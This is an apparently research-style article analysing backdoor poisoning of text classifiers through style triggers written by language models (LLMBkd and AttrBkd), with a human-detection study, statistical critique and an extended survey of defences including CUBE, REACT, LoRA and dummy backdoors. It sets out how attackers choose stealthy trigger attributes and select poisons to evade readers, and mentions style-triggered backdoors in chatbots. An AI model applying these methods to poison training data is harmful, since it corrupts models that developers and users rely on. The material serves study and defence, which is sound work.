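Attentive readers can spot many of the poisons that a perplexity filter misses, especially those in an obvious style such as biblical English. Attackers can try to avoid detection by using one feature of a style instead of the whole style. This narrower trigger usually still worked, but in a test with seven readers it wasn't clearly harder to notice than the full style.

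### What gives a whole style away

A bold style uses distinctive words and formatting. Llama 3's film reviews in biblical style contain phrases such as "behold" and "it came to pass", and its reviews in tweet style often end in hashtags. In tweet style, "routine, harmless diversion and little else" becomes "Just another day, another distraction. #RoutineLife #SameOldStory". The classifier learns the style because almost no clean review looks like this, and a reader may notice it for the same reason. A developer who notices one "behold" can search the rest of the data for the word.

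Wei and colleagues nevertheless call style triggers, including the biblical one, imperceptible. They argue that the rewrites are fluent and keep the original meaning, and they use perplexity to measure how natural the texts are. One of their examples, a question about databases, begins "What manner of structure of data shall be fashioned". This is grammatical, but few people would think it an ordinary question.

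### AttrBkd: one attribute as the trigger

Wencong You and Daniel Lowd designed AttrBkd to avoid these giveaways. Its trigger is a style attribute, meaning one narrow feature of writing. Biblical English combines many attributes, including archaic words, a solemn tone, unusual word order and repetition. An AttrBkd attacker chooses one attribute, describes it in a sentence, and has the generator rewrite texts to match. The rest of the procedure is the same as for LLMBkd, including the sentiment instruction for film reviews and optional poison selection.

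When the attribute is informal language and internet slang, the same fragment becomes "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." The hashtags are gone, and the sentence could pass for a casual review. Old-fashioned diction is harder to hide, because a reader is as likely to notice "doth" as "behold". In LLMBkd's biblical version of another review, Campanella "did strike a balance most divine", and in AttrBkd's version, "Campanella doth strike the perfect chord".

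The difficult step is finding an attribute rare enough for the classifier to learn but ordinary enough for readers to overlook. Wencong You and Daniel Lowd propose three sources of such attributes.

The first is an existing attack. The attacker takes a small sample of its poisons and asks a language model to list five style attributes of each, ignoring the topic. Many answers describe the same attribute in different words, so a second, smaller model measures how similar they are and groups the close matches. The attacker then chooses an attribute from one of the largest groups. The main experiments used this method.

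The attacker can also find a style in the clean data itself. A system called LISA describes a text using 768 fixed statements about its author, such as "The author is avoiding the use of numbers." The attacker keeps the 100 statements that best fit each clean text, counts how often each one appears across the dataset, and chooses one of the rarest. A tenth to a fifth of the training data is enough for this. For film reviews, one of the rare statements was that the author uses parentheses to add information.

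Finally, the attacker can show a language model five attributes and ask for 20 more. The suggestions included repetition for emphasis, historical references, and humour and sarcasm. The attacker needs the five examples, but not the clean data or poisons from an older attack.

At least one "style attribute" found in these ways is closer to a topic than a style. Addsent inserts the phrase "I watch this 3D movie", and the attribute taken from it was an emphasis on the film's visuals and 3D technology.

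### The test with seven readers

You and Lowd hired seven students, all native English speakers from outside the project, to read texts from ten attacks on SST-2. Five were existing attacks: Addsent, SynBkd, and three versions of LLMBkd (biblical style, tweet style and plain rewriting). The other five were AttrBkd attacks, each using an attribute taken from one of the first five. Llama 3 wrote all the LLMBkd and AttrBkd texts. The researchers restored normal capitals and spacing so that SST-2's odd formatting would not distract the readers.

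The students did three tasks in order:

1. **Sentiment.** They labelled 220 texts as positive, negative or unclear. There were 20 texts from each attack and 20 original reviews.
2. **Similarity.** They compared 20 original reviews with ten altered versions of each. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each version kept the meaning, and how closely it matched the original's grammar and style.
3. **Picking out odd texts.** They read pages of 20 texts, each with ten original reviews and one poison from every attack, and picked out the texts that seemed likely to be poison.

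The third task gives the attack invisibility rate, which is the share of an attack's poisons that readers fail to pick out. Each attack had 20 poisons and each poison had seven readers, so the rate is

$$\text{attack invisibility rate} = \frac{\text{number of times a reader missed one of the attack's poisons}}{20 \times 7}$$

Readers missed the biblical-style poison 51 times out of 140, or 36.4%. They also flag some clean texts by mistake, so they might not miss even a perfectly hidden attack 100% of the time. They would miss it as often as they leave clean texts unflagged.

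The table compares each attack with its attribute version. Each cell gives the invisibility rate, then the attack success rate with 5% poison and poison selection.

| Existing attack | Invisibility, success | Attribute taken from it | Invisibility, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | 22.1%, 95.7% | emphasis on 3D visuals | 72.1%, 72.0% |
| SynBkd | 37.9%, 80.6% | short, choppy sentences | 64.3%, 99.8% |
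| LLMBkd, Bible | 36.4%, 99.6% | old-fashioned diction | 45.0%, 99.7% |
| LLMBkd, tweets | 54.3%, 95.9% | informal language and slang | 64.3%, 97.3% |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | 93.6%, 10.9% | conversational, engaging tone | 76.4%, 83.3% |

In the existing attacks, the more effective triggers are easier to spot. The biblical style and Addsent succeeded more than 95% of the time, but readers caught most of their poisons. Plain rewriting hardly works as a trigger, though readers almost never noticed it.

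AttrBkd makes the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness less severe. Short, choppy sentences gave the best combination of the two in the test, with a success rate of almost 100%, and readers missed nearly two-thirds of the poisons. But the two attributes that readers noticed least, the conversational tone and the 3D visuals, were also the two least effective.

The plain-rewriting pair also shows that naming an attribute in the instruction has a large effect. The conversational tone came from Llama 3's plain rewrites, so they already had it to some extent. When the instruction explicitly asked for this tone, the success rate rose from 11% to 83%, while the invisibility rate fell from 94% to 76%. Llama 3 probably exaggerated the tone when instructed to use it.

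### Which differences could be chance?

With only 20 texts per attack, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. If all the votes were independent, the standard error of a rate $p$ based on $n$ votes would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. But a poison with a strange word in it will probably catch several readers' attention, so seven votes on one text tell us less than seven votes on different texts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two readers' votes on the same text, the effective number of votes is

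$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{140}{1 + 6\rho}$$

This is 140 if the readers' votes are unrelated and 20 if they always agree. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for both cases.

| Existing attack | Change in invisibility with the attribute | Margin if votes are unrelated | Margin if readers always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | +50 | ±10 | ±27 |
| SynBkd | +26 | ±11 | ±30 |
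| LLMBkd, Bible | +9 | ±11 | ±30 |
| LLMBkd, tweets | +10 | ±11 | ±30 |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | −17 | ±8 | ±21 |

The Addsent difference is too large to be chance under either assumption. The SynBkd difference is also too large to be chance unless the correlation is above about 0.7, and the same is true of the plain-rewriting difference unless the correlation is above about 0.6. Such strong agreement would be surprising on a question this subjective, so both differences are probably real.

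The changes for biblical style and tweets are within the margin of error, even if the votes are independent. Averaging the two pairs gives a gain of 9 points with a margin of error of about 8, so there may be a small effect. These pairs are the most important for AttrBkd because each compares a bold style with one of its own attributes, using the same generator for both.

You and Lowd report an average improvement of 15.6 percentage points over the five pairs. Most of this comes from Addsent, and the other four pairs average only 7 points. The large gains for Addsent and SynBkd mainly show that a language model's rewrite is less noticeable than a phrase inserted mid-sentence or a garbled paraphrase. LLMBkd already has that advantage, and its three pairs gain less than one point on average because the loss on plain rewriting cancels the gains on the other two.

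The choice of style has a clearer effect on detection than switching from a whole style to a single attribute. Readers missed 36% of the biblical poisons but 94% of the plain rewrites. Tweet style was also less noticeable than old-fashioned diction in this sample, even though it is a whole style and old-fashioned diction is only an attribute.

### Would ordinary annotators notice?

The students had several advantages over ordinary annotators. They knew that some texts were poisoned, and half the texts on each page were, a much higher share than in a dataset with 5% poison. You and Lowd also gave them a practice round with examples and explanations. By then they had done the first two tasks, which took an estimated two and a half hours and were partly meant to show them what poisoned texts look like.

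Annotators who label film reviews have a different job, which is to decide whether each review is positive. A review in biblical style can make that clear, so an annotator may find it odd but still label it correctly and not report it. Careless annotators, like the crowd workers in the 2023 label check, would be even less likely to report it. An ordinary labelling round would therefore probably miss more of the poisons than the students did.

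However, the test made detection harder in one respect. Each page had only one poison from each attack, so a reader never saw the same trigger twice on a page. In a real attack, all the poisons share one trigger and one label. A reader might ignore one biblical review but become suspicious after several, especially if they were all positive.

Suppose a developer reads 100 random texts from SST-2 with 5% poison and spots poisons as often as the students did. Of the roughly five poisons in the sample, the developer would flag about three if the trigger is biblical style and about two if it is informal language and slang. With 1% poison, the sample would contain only about one. In this example, planting fewer poisons hides the attack better than switching from biblical style to informal language and slang. The developer would also have to distinguish the flagged poisons from any clean reviews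 that looked odd.

Another user study suggests that people notice triggers that clash with their surroundings. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether 34 students, 18 of them graduate students in computer science, could identify the text containing a trigger. When the trigger was the text's topic, they did worse than chance. Inserted sentences were easier to find, but rewriting them to suit the subject made them somewhat less obvious. The study concerns backdoors in language models and did not test writing styles.

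### Why did so many SynBkd labels look wrong?

In the sentiment task, the students agreed with only 17.7% of SynBkd's labels, even though 80 out of 100 were right in the 2023 check. Poison selection could explain the difference, because it tends to pick paraphrases that have lost their positive meaning. You and Lowd used it with every attack, but the description of the 2023 check does not mention it.

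Paraphrases that no longer have a clear positive meaning could fill the whole poison set. SST-2 has roughly 3,460 positive training reviews. If a fifth of their paraphrases lost that meaning, there would be about 690 bad candidates, twice the 346 poisons needed for a 5% attack.

But selection applies only to the texts that the attacker plants, which are all labelled positive. The students judged ten positive and ten negative texts from each attack, so the negative ones must be the kind that the attacker submits later, which normally do not go through selection.

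You and Lowd left out texts with missing answers, so the 17.7% figure is consistent with three right answers out of 17. At least seven of those 17 texts were negative. If 80% of the negative labels were right, as in 2023, we would expect at least five or six right answers even if every planted text was mislabelled. The chance of getting three or fewer is about 3% with seven negative texts, and lower with more. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

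The 2025 readers may also have found SynBkd's paraphrases harder to understand. In the similarity task, which started from randomly chosen clean reviews, they gave SynBkd 2.1 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, the lowest score of the ten attacks. If they often answered "unclear", the share of correct labels would fall even without selection.

A mistake in recording the labels could also explain this result. Reversing the labels would make up to 14 of the 17 answers (82%) right, which is close to the 2023 result. I see no other sign of such a mistake, but this result is strange enough that it should not count as firm evidence about SynBkd. Checking the labels of the same paraphrases before and after selection would help settle the question.

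Addsent's 69% is even weaker evidence. It is consistent with nine correct answers out of 13, and the difference from the 93% for original reviews could be chance. Inserting a phrase about a 3D movie should rarely turn praise into criticism. If the drop is real, the selection process may have favored reviews whose sentiment was already unclear.

Choosing which reviews to poison can also make SynBkd more effective without favouring bad paraphrases. Kirci and Gursoy chose the reviews before paraphrasing them. On SST-2, with RoBERTa as the victim, SynBkd's success rate rose from 24% with random choice to 56% with the hardest reviews. It reached 42% even when they used only reviews that the stand-in classified correctly.

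The students agreed with every label on the AttrBkd texts for four of the five attributes, and with 93% of the labels for old-fashioned diction. These samples were just as small, but they provide no evidence that AttrBkd depends on wrong labels.

### Automatic scores and human readers

You and Lowd also scored the ten attacks with automatic measures that researchers often use in place of human readers. The table compares three of these measures with the readers' results for six of the attacks. ParaScore uses a language model to rate how well one text paraphrases another. The scores labelled USE come from a smaller model trained on paraphrases, although USE stands for Universal Sentence Encoder, which is a different system.

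| Trigger | Change in perplexity | USE | ParaScore | Invisibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | −123 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 22% |
| SynBkd | −197 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 38% |
| LLMBkd, Bible | −271 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 36% |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | −267 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 94% |
| Emphasis on 3D visuals | −307 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Short, choppy sentences | −195 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 64% |

Biblical style and plain rewriting lower perplexity by almost the same amount, but readers missed 36% of the poisoned texts in Biblical style and 94% of the plainly rewritten ones. Biblical English can be very predictable and still look out of place among film reviews.

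Addsent has the highest USE and ParaScore scores of all ten attacks because it keeps every original word. Readers still caught it most often, because they saw "I watch this 3D movie" in the middle of a sentence.

Across the ten attacks, the rank correlation with invisibility is about 0.5 for perplexity (with lower perplexity counted as better), 0.1 for ParaScore and −0.1 for USE. These estimates are rough, because with only ten attacks a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The students' ratings of grammar and style, from the second task, correlate with invisibility at about 0.85.

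The similarity scores may still be useful for comparing similar attacks. The eight attacks other than Addsent and SynBkd all consist of rewrites by Llama 3, and among these eight the correlation for ParaScore rises to about 0.7. That is still not statistically significant with so few attacks, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from comparing very different ways of altering a text.

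Average perplexity can also change for reasons that have little to do with the trigger. On the blog posts, every attack lowered it by about 22,000, including Addsent, which adds only a short phrase. A few posts with enormous perplexity probably dominated the clean average. The change also depends on the generator. On SST-2, the contemporary slang attribute lowered average perplexity by 132 with Llama 3 and raised it by 460 with GPT-4o.

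### Success on other data and models

You and Lowd tested four attributes from each of the three sources, again using selection, 5% poison, and Llama 3 as the generator. Each cell gives the four attributes' average success rate against RoBERTa, then the lowest.

| Source of the attributes | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks | 95%, 83% | 94%, 84% |
| Rare in the clean data (LISA) | 86%, 59% | 79%, 42% |
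| A language model's suggestions | 93%, 84% | 96%, 91% |

Attributes suggested by a language model did about as well as those taken from existing attacks, so an attacker does not need to copy an existing one. Attributes from LISA were less reliable, and some are too vague to give the generator a definite style. The weakest attribute on AG News was "The author is making a simple observation", which describes much ordinary news. On SST-2, the weakest was that the author "is able to command information".

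On the blog posts, attacks using each of the 12 attributes succeeded at least 88% of the time. These rates are a poor measure of the attributes, because even a clean classifier gets many of these posts wrong.

The AG News results have a different problem. The target class is "world", and two of the four attributes taken from existing attacks were poetic language about a conflict and political terminology that conveys conflict. These succeeded 99% and 97% of the time. A business or sports story rewritten in the language of political conflict may look like world news even to a clean classifier, or to a person. You and Lowd do not report how a clean classifier labels these texts, so we can't tell how much of this success comes from the poison. Other attributes on AG News, such as exclamations and analogies, don't have this problem and also succeeded about 99% of the time.

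Changing the victim model made little difference. Averaged over the 12 attributes, the success rate on SST-2 was 91% against RoBERTa, 93% against BERT and 95% against XLNet. On AG News it was between 87% and 90% for all three.

The choice of generator mattered more. You and Lowd also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Mixtral, an open model, and found that Llama 3 expressed the attributes most strongly. With Llama 3, AttrBkd often succeeded more than 90% of the time with just 1% poison, while the other generators could need more to be as effective. The other generators' rewrites also stayed closer to the originals. For old-fashioned diction on SST-2, the USE score was 0.63 with Llama 3 and 0.75 with GPT-4o. The students read only Llama 3's texts, so GPT-4o's versions might be harder to notice than the invisibility rates suggest, but an attacker might have to plant more of them.

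## Which defences reduce the attack?

A developer who has discovered an LLMBkd attack and identified its style can weaken the backdoor considerably by adding training texts in that style with other labels. Without that knowledge, the best automatic defence is probably CUBE, which discards unusual groups of training texts but often misses the poison completely. Most other defences make little difference.

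Training-time defences remove suspicious texts from the training data, and inference-time defences check each text that a user submits to the finished classifier. Besides ONION, Wencong You and colleagues tested two defences of each kind against their own attack. The table gives the attack's success rates for biblical style with poison selection, when 1% of the training data is poisoned.

| Defence | What it checks | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
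|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| BKI | keywords in the training data | 55.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CUBE | groups in the training data | 55.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| RAP | effect of adding a rare word | 95.1% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| STRIP | effect of changing many words | 96.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

### Searching for a keyword

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) measures how much each word in a training text changes the classifier's internal state. It combines these scores across the training set to find the word most likely to be a trigger, then deletes every text that contains it.

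Deleting every training example that contains a particular word works if all the poisons share that word, such as "cf". Poisons in biblical style share a way of writing, but some may contain "behold", others "hath" and others neither word. If a third of the 69 poisons in SST-2 contain "behold", deleting them leaves 46 from which the model can still learn the style.

BKI's partial success on SST-2 fits this explanation, since biblical English has more distinctive words than most styles. BKI cut the attack's success rate only from 98% to 83% for the sports-commentator style, and not at all for Gen-Z style. When You and Lowd repeated the test with 5% poison and Llama 3 as the generator, the success rate for biblical style stayed at 99.6% despite BKI, perhaps because deleting a third of 346 poisoned examples still leaves about 230.

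### Looking for groups of similar texts

CUBE trains a classifier on the suspect data and discards texts whose internal representations set them apart from the rest. A representation is a list of numbers, and similar texts have similar representations. Unpoisoned texts with the same label should form one large group. Poisoned texts may form a small group of their own, because the classifier has learned to recognise them by the trigger.

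CUBE's main assumption is that the poisons have something in common, which is still true when they share a style. But correct labels make them harder to separate from clean reviews. A correctly labelled poison differs from the positive reviews around it only in style, without the difference in content that a mislabelled hostile review would have.

The number of poisons probably matters too, because a few dozen texts may be too few to form a recognisable group. At a rate of 1%, there are 58 poisons in HSOL, 69 in SST-2, 72 in ToxiGen and 1,080 in AG News, the only one of the four datasets on which CUBE worked well. In a later test with 346 poisons in SST-2, CUBE reduced the success of biblical style to 6%, compared with 56% when there were 69. The later test also used a different generator, so the number of poisons may not explain the whole difference.

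Wencong You and Daniel Lowd also tested CUBE against AttrBkd, which uses a single attribute of a style as its trigger. The table compares two whole styles with one attribute of each on SST-2, at a 5% poisoning rate. The other two defences, BadActs and MDP, are discussed below.

| Defence | Biblical style | Old-fashioned diction | Tweet style | Informal language and slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.7% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
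| CUBE | 6.0% | 43.5% | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| BadActs | 42.7% | 79.5% | 59.4% | 71.3% |
| MDP | 78.3% | 87.1% | 37.0% | 83.0% |

CUBE seems to stop about half of the AttrBkd attacks on average. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and the averages suggest that CUBE either removed nearly all the poison in a run or missed it completely. Suppose it missed the old-fashioned diction in two runs, leaving an attack success rate of 99.7%, and did as well in the other three as it did against biblical style, leaving 6.0%. The average would be 43.5%, which matches the reported figure, although some of the paper's tables give 45.3%. The same calculation for informal language, with two failures and three runs at zero, gives 38.9%, which also matches.

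Results on the other datasets show the same pattern. You and Lowd tested 12 attributes on AG News. CUBE reduced the attack success rate to between 9% and 22% for eight of them, and made little or no difference for the other four. Two of those four were versions of repetition for emphasis. A third was political terminology, which may make a text look like world news even without poisoning. If so, cleaning the training data would not help.

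With CUBE, the attack success rate on the blog posts was between 49% and 54% for ten of the 12 attributes and above 94% for the other two. You and Lowd treat these results as mixed, but CUBE may have removed nearly all the poison in the ten cases. Even a clean classifier often mislabels these posts, so it may well put about half of the test posts in the target class.

If CUBE does fail at random in some runs, a developer could run it several times with different random seeds and remove every text that any run flags. This would take more computing and probably discard more clean data. It would not help with attributes that CUBE misses every time.

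### Testing how stable a prediction is

RAP, STRIP and MDP all alter a submitted text slightly and measure how the classifier's output changes. They depend on a trigger making the prediction either unusually stable or unusually sensitive to these changes.

RAP adds a rare word that the defender has tuned to lower the classifier's confidence in the target class. Suppose this word lowers a clean text's probability of being in that class from 0.90 to 0.70. A text with a strong trigger such as "cf" might start at 0.999, and the same shift in log-odds would lower it only to 0.996. RAP treats such a small drop as a sign of a trigger.

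STRIP makes many copies of the text, changes different words in each, and measures how much the predictions vary. For $n$ copies, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that copy $i$ belongs to class $k$, the measure is the average entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{ik}\log_2 p_{ik}$$

With two classes, a copy with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 contributes about 0.08 before averaging, and a copy with 0.7 and 0.3 contributes about 0.88. A low $H$ means the prediction stays largely the same despite the changes, as expected if a short trigger remains in most of the copies.

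STRIP changes many words, which can damage a style, so its copies of a review in biblical style may lose the trigger along with the content. Their predictions would then vary like those of a clean text. RAP leaves the style intact, so its failure is harder to explain. One possibility is that a style gives a less extreme probability than a rare token does. If it gives 0.93, the push in the example lowers it to about 0.78, which looks like a normal drop. Another is that many clean texts also have very stable predictions, which would force the defender to set a lenient threshold.

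Across the four LLMBkd styles and four datasets in the 2023 experiments, RAP never lowered the attack's success rate by more than about three percentage points. STRIP lowered the success rate of the Gen-Z style by 21 points on SST-2 and nine on HSOL, but no other result by more than four. Both defences also wrongly reject some clean texts. In the 2025 tests on AG News, RAP had no effect on the biblical-style attack but reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 70%.

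MDP assumes that a trigger makes a text more sensitive to changes, the opposite of what STRIP assumes. It hides random words and measures how far the text's representation moves, using a few trusted texts as reference points. Hiding a trigger word such as "cf" disables the backdoor and moves the representation a long way, while hiding an ordinary word has little effect. When the trigger is a style, there is no single word to hide, so the representation should move only gradually.

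MDP's results support this explanation. It worked best against tweet style, cutting the attack's success rate to 37%, possibly because that style depends heavily on a few hashtags. The informal-language attribute has no hashtags, and its success rate stayed at 83%. On AG News, the biblical-style attack still succeeded 96% of the time against MDP.

### Correcting unusual activations

BadActs corrects abnormal activations, which are the numbers that a classifier's artificial neurons produce as it processes a text. It learns the normal range of each activation from clean texts. When a submitted text produces values outside that range, BadActs pulls them back towards it, and the classifier makes its prediction from the corrected values.

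BadActs assumes that a trigger of any form produces activations outside the normal range, so it should detect a style trigger better than a search for a single word would. But the closer a style is to ordinary writing, the more its activations should overlap with normal ones. As this would predict, on SST-2 BadActs cut the attack success rate to 43% for biblical style but only to 80% for old-fashioned diction.

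BadActs did much better on AG News, where it reduced the attack success rate for all 12 AttrBkd attributes to between 2% and 17%. On the blog posts, it left the rate for biblical style at 100%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about seven to nine percentage points on SST-2, from around 94% to between 85% and 88%, and by about three points on AG News. An error rate that rises from 6% to 14% would be a serious drawback for a developer who has no evidence of an attack.

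### REACT: giving the style other labels

REACT is the defence that You and colleagues proposed alongside LLMBkd. The developer first has to discover that someone is using a backdoor, collect several texts that got through, and work out the style from them. The developer then adds new texts in that style with other labels, called "antidotes", and retrains the classifier, without having to find the poisons. The experiment that showed the classifier's reliance on the style used the same method.

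You et al. tested REACT with 0.1 to 0.8 antidotes per poison. At 0.8, the SST-2 training set contains 69 poisons and about 55 antidotes, so only 56% of the texts in the attack's style are labelled positive. A language model can write the antidotes as easily as the poisons. The table gives the attack's success rates without and with REACT at this ratio.

| Style | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
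|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 96.7%, 50.7% | 99.9%, 4.8% | 99.0%, 25.8% | 99.9%, 37.7% |
| Gen-Z | 96.6%, 56.2% | 89.5%, 23.5% | 94.4%, 23.0% | 99.6%, 30.7% |
| Sports commentator | 97.5%, 58.9% | 95.8%, 40.0% | 91.9%, 27.1% | 99.4%, 35.9% |
| Plain rewriting | 39.7%, 21.7% | 85.4%, 20.6% | 50.3%, 15.5% | 96.1%, 32.7% |

REACT was the only defence in the experiment that weakened every LLMBkd attack, and it barely changed clean accuracy. It also cut the success rate of Addsent, an attack that inserts a sentence, from 86% to 22% on SST-2, so the defence is not limited to style-based attacks.

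You et al. conclude that REACT beats the other defences on all four datasets, but their results include exceptions. On AG News, CUBE left the attack success rate at 18% for the biblical style and 14% for the Gen-Z style, both well below REACT's figures, and it did so without knowing the style.

More than half of the attacks in the three bold styles still succeeded on SST-2 after REACT. Poison selection may be part of the reason, since hard poisons push the classifier strongly towards using the style, and an antidote with obviously hostile content pushes it back less. If so, choosing hard antidotes, or using more antidotes than poisons, should help. The experiments used at most 0.8 antidotes per poison.

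In practice, the developer may misidentify the style. Someone who sees a few biblical texts might write antidotes in Shakespearean English, which shares only some of the vocabulary. An AttrBkd trigger such as short, choppy sentences would be even harder to identify from a few examples. Because REACT starts from successful attacks, it cannot prevent the first ones.

### Changing how the classifier learns

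Other defences make training less sensitive to poison, so the developer does not need to know the trigger. Gupta and Krishna tested several of these defences against clean-label poison with a rare token as the trigger. One defence splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. If an attacker plants 69 poisoned examples and the developer makes 100 parts, at least 31 parts contain no poison, and most of the others contain one or two poisoned examples.

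One defence splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. This reduces the attack's success, but leaves each classifier with little training data. On Gupta and Krishna's version of SST-2, using 100 parts reduced the attack's success from 100% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. With five parts, clean accuracy stayed at 94%, but the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole training set reduced the attack's success to 36% and clean accuracy to 90%.

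Paraphrasing could work well against style triggers, since rewriting the text in neutral prose should remove most of the style. But Gupta and Krishna tested none of these methods on style triggers, whether or not a language model wrote them.

A more recent proposal limits how much the classifier can change during fine-tuning. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique for cheap training. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

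$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so LoRA adjusts only 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

Fine-tuning only a small share of a model's parameters might block clean-label poison. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024) argues that a correctly labelled text gives the model only an indirect reason to connect the trigger with the label, so a model that can adjust few parameters may not learn the connection. The paper is mainly about an attack that gets round this by transferring the backdoor from one model to another, which an attacker who can only add data cannot do.

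Researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore tested LoRA as a defence against ProAttack, a clean-label attack whose trigger is the wording of the instruction that accompanies a text, according to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*. In one test of earlier defences, 97% to 100% of ProAttack's manipulations got through, according to NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers*. LoRA substantially reduced the attack's success on several datasets and largely preserved clean accuracy. It also worked against clean-label attacks that insert words or sentences.

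LoRA's protection depends on a low rank, and attacks succeeded more often as the rank rose. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice".

These tests did not include styles written by a language model, and the results may not carry over to them. A pretrained model has seen plenty of biblical English and very likely already represents it as a distinct kind of text. Connecting that existing feature to a label may take only a small adjustment, as learning sentiment with LoRA does. A meaningless token or an arbitrary instruction may require more new learning.

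Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this doubt in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They used LoRA to plant backdoors in three chatbot models, with Shakespearean style as one trigger. The style backdoor worked 87% to 93% of the time when they trained the models on 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, so the training signal was much more direct than in a clean-label attack. But the result shows that LoRA does not prevent a model from learning a style as a trigger.

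### Repairing a finished model

Iwahana and colleagues propose a way to remove such backdoors without knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor that has the same effect but a known trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. The two backdoors seem to rely on many of the same internal mechanisms, so removing the dummy largely removes the original.

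On Llama, this defence cut the Shakespearean trigger's success rate from 93% to 7% (seven of 99 test requests). Ordinary training on refusals left the rate at 88%. General helpfulness scores did not fall on Llama, but they did on one of the other models.

The defender does have to know what the attacker wants the model to do, because a dummy backdoor with a different purpose did not reliably remove the original. This is easy to guess for an abuse filter, since an attacker will usually want abusive texts to pass as acceptable. With a four-class news classifier, the defender might have to try each class. The method would therefore complement REACT, which requires knowing the trigger's style but not the attacker's purpose. So far, though, the evidence comes from models that generate text, and the style triggers follow StyleBkd's design rather than LLMBkd's.

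Pruning removes parts of the model that seem unnecessary for clean texts, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads, which let a model relate words to each other. They removed the least important heads until accuracy on clean data fell below 85%, then restored the last ones removed and fine-tuned the model again.

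Chapagain and colleagues tested six versions of pruning on BERT with StyleBkd poison that carried wrong labels. Fine-tuning on clean data without pruning left 35.4% of negative texts misclassified as positive. The best version of pruning reduced this to 28.1%, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate reached 28.2% without pruning. They don't report a clean model's error rate on the same texts, so some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor. Neither result is much evidence of how well these defences work against clean-label poison from a prompted language model.

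LoRA does not remove a backdoor that is already in a model. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), BERT and RoBERTa models had backdoors in their weights before LoRA fine-tuning, and the attacks usually still succeeded nearly 100% of the time afterwards. A developer who hopes LoRA will block poison therefore needs to start with a clean pretrained model.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests a clean-label image attack with a diffuse trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture much as a style runs through a whole text. Older repair methods removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 18 to 76 percentage points, because they also overwrote features the model needs for clean images. A small LoRA correction removed it with less loss of accuracy, but the defender had to know the target class, and every method for finding that class failed on this attack.

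### What a dataset curator can check

An attacker who can only contribute data must submit the poisons through some source, so a curator can start by checking where each text came from. If the dataset records the website, account and date for each text, the curator can look for a new or little-known source that supplies texts with mostly one label, then train the classifier with and without that source and compare the predictions. This will miss an attacker who spreads 69 reviews over 69 accounts. Several of these defences also require trusted data, which can be texts from before the data collection became public or from contributors the curator knows.

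The second check is whether any style is tied to one label. A curator could run LISA, the tool that AttrBkd attackers can use to find rare styles, on every training text and count the labels for each of its 768 style statements. If style were unrelated to label in a balanced two-class dataset, the chance that 18 texts with a given style would all share a label is about 1 in 131,000. Across all 768 statements, the chance of even one such false alarm is less than 1%. A 1% attack on SST-2 plants nearly four times as many texts as the 18 in this example.

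The list will also contain genuine patterns, such as exclamation marks in enthusiastic reviews, because some styles naturally correlate with labels. LISA also makes mistakes and has no statement for many possible styles. To test a suspicious style, the curator can have a language model rewrite texts from the other classes in that style and check that the meaning is unchanged. The curator then gives the rewrites to two classifiers, one trained on all the data and one trained without the suspicious texts. If only the first classifier assigns most of the rewrites to the suspected target class, the style is probably a backdoor trigger. None of the papers above tested this procedure, but it uses the same kind of texts as REACT, so the curator could add the rewrites to the training data as antidotes.

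## Does the method work against models that generate text?

A writing style can act as a trigger in models that generate text, but the main experiments pair the style with answers that a careful reviewer would reject. The attacks with more acceptable answers use a different kind of trigger or none. LLMBkd's combination of a style trigger, correct labels and an attacker who only supplies data is therefore largely untested on chatbots.

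### What counts as a correct answer?

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on instructions paired with written answers. The answer serves as the label. A request for dinner-party ideas has many good answers, so "correctly labelled" can only mean that a reviewer would accept the answer for that instruction.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) uses a weaker standard, calling an attack clean-label if the planted text is grammatical and meaningful. This standard excludes random words but allows a polite refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly, which most reviewers would mark as a bad answer.

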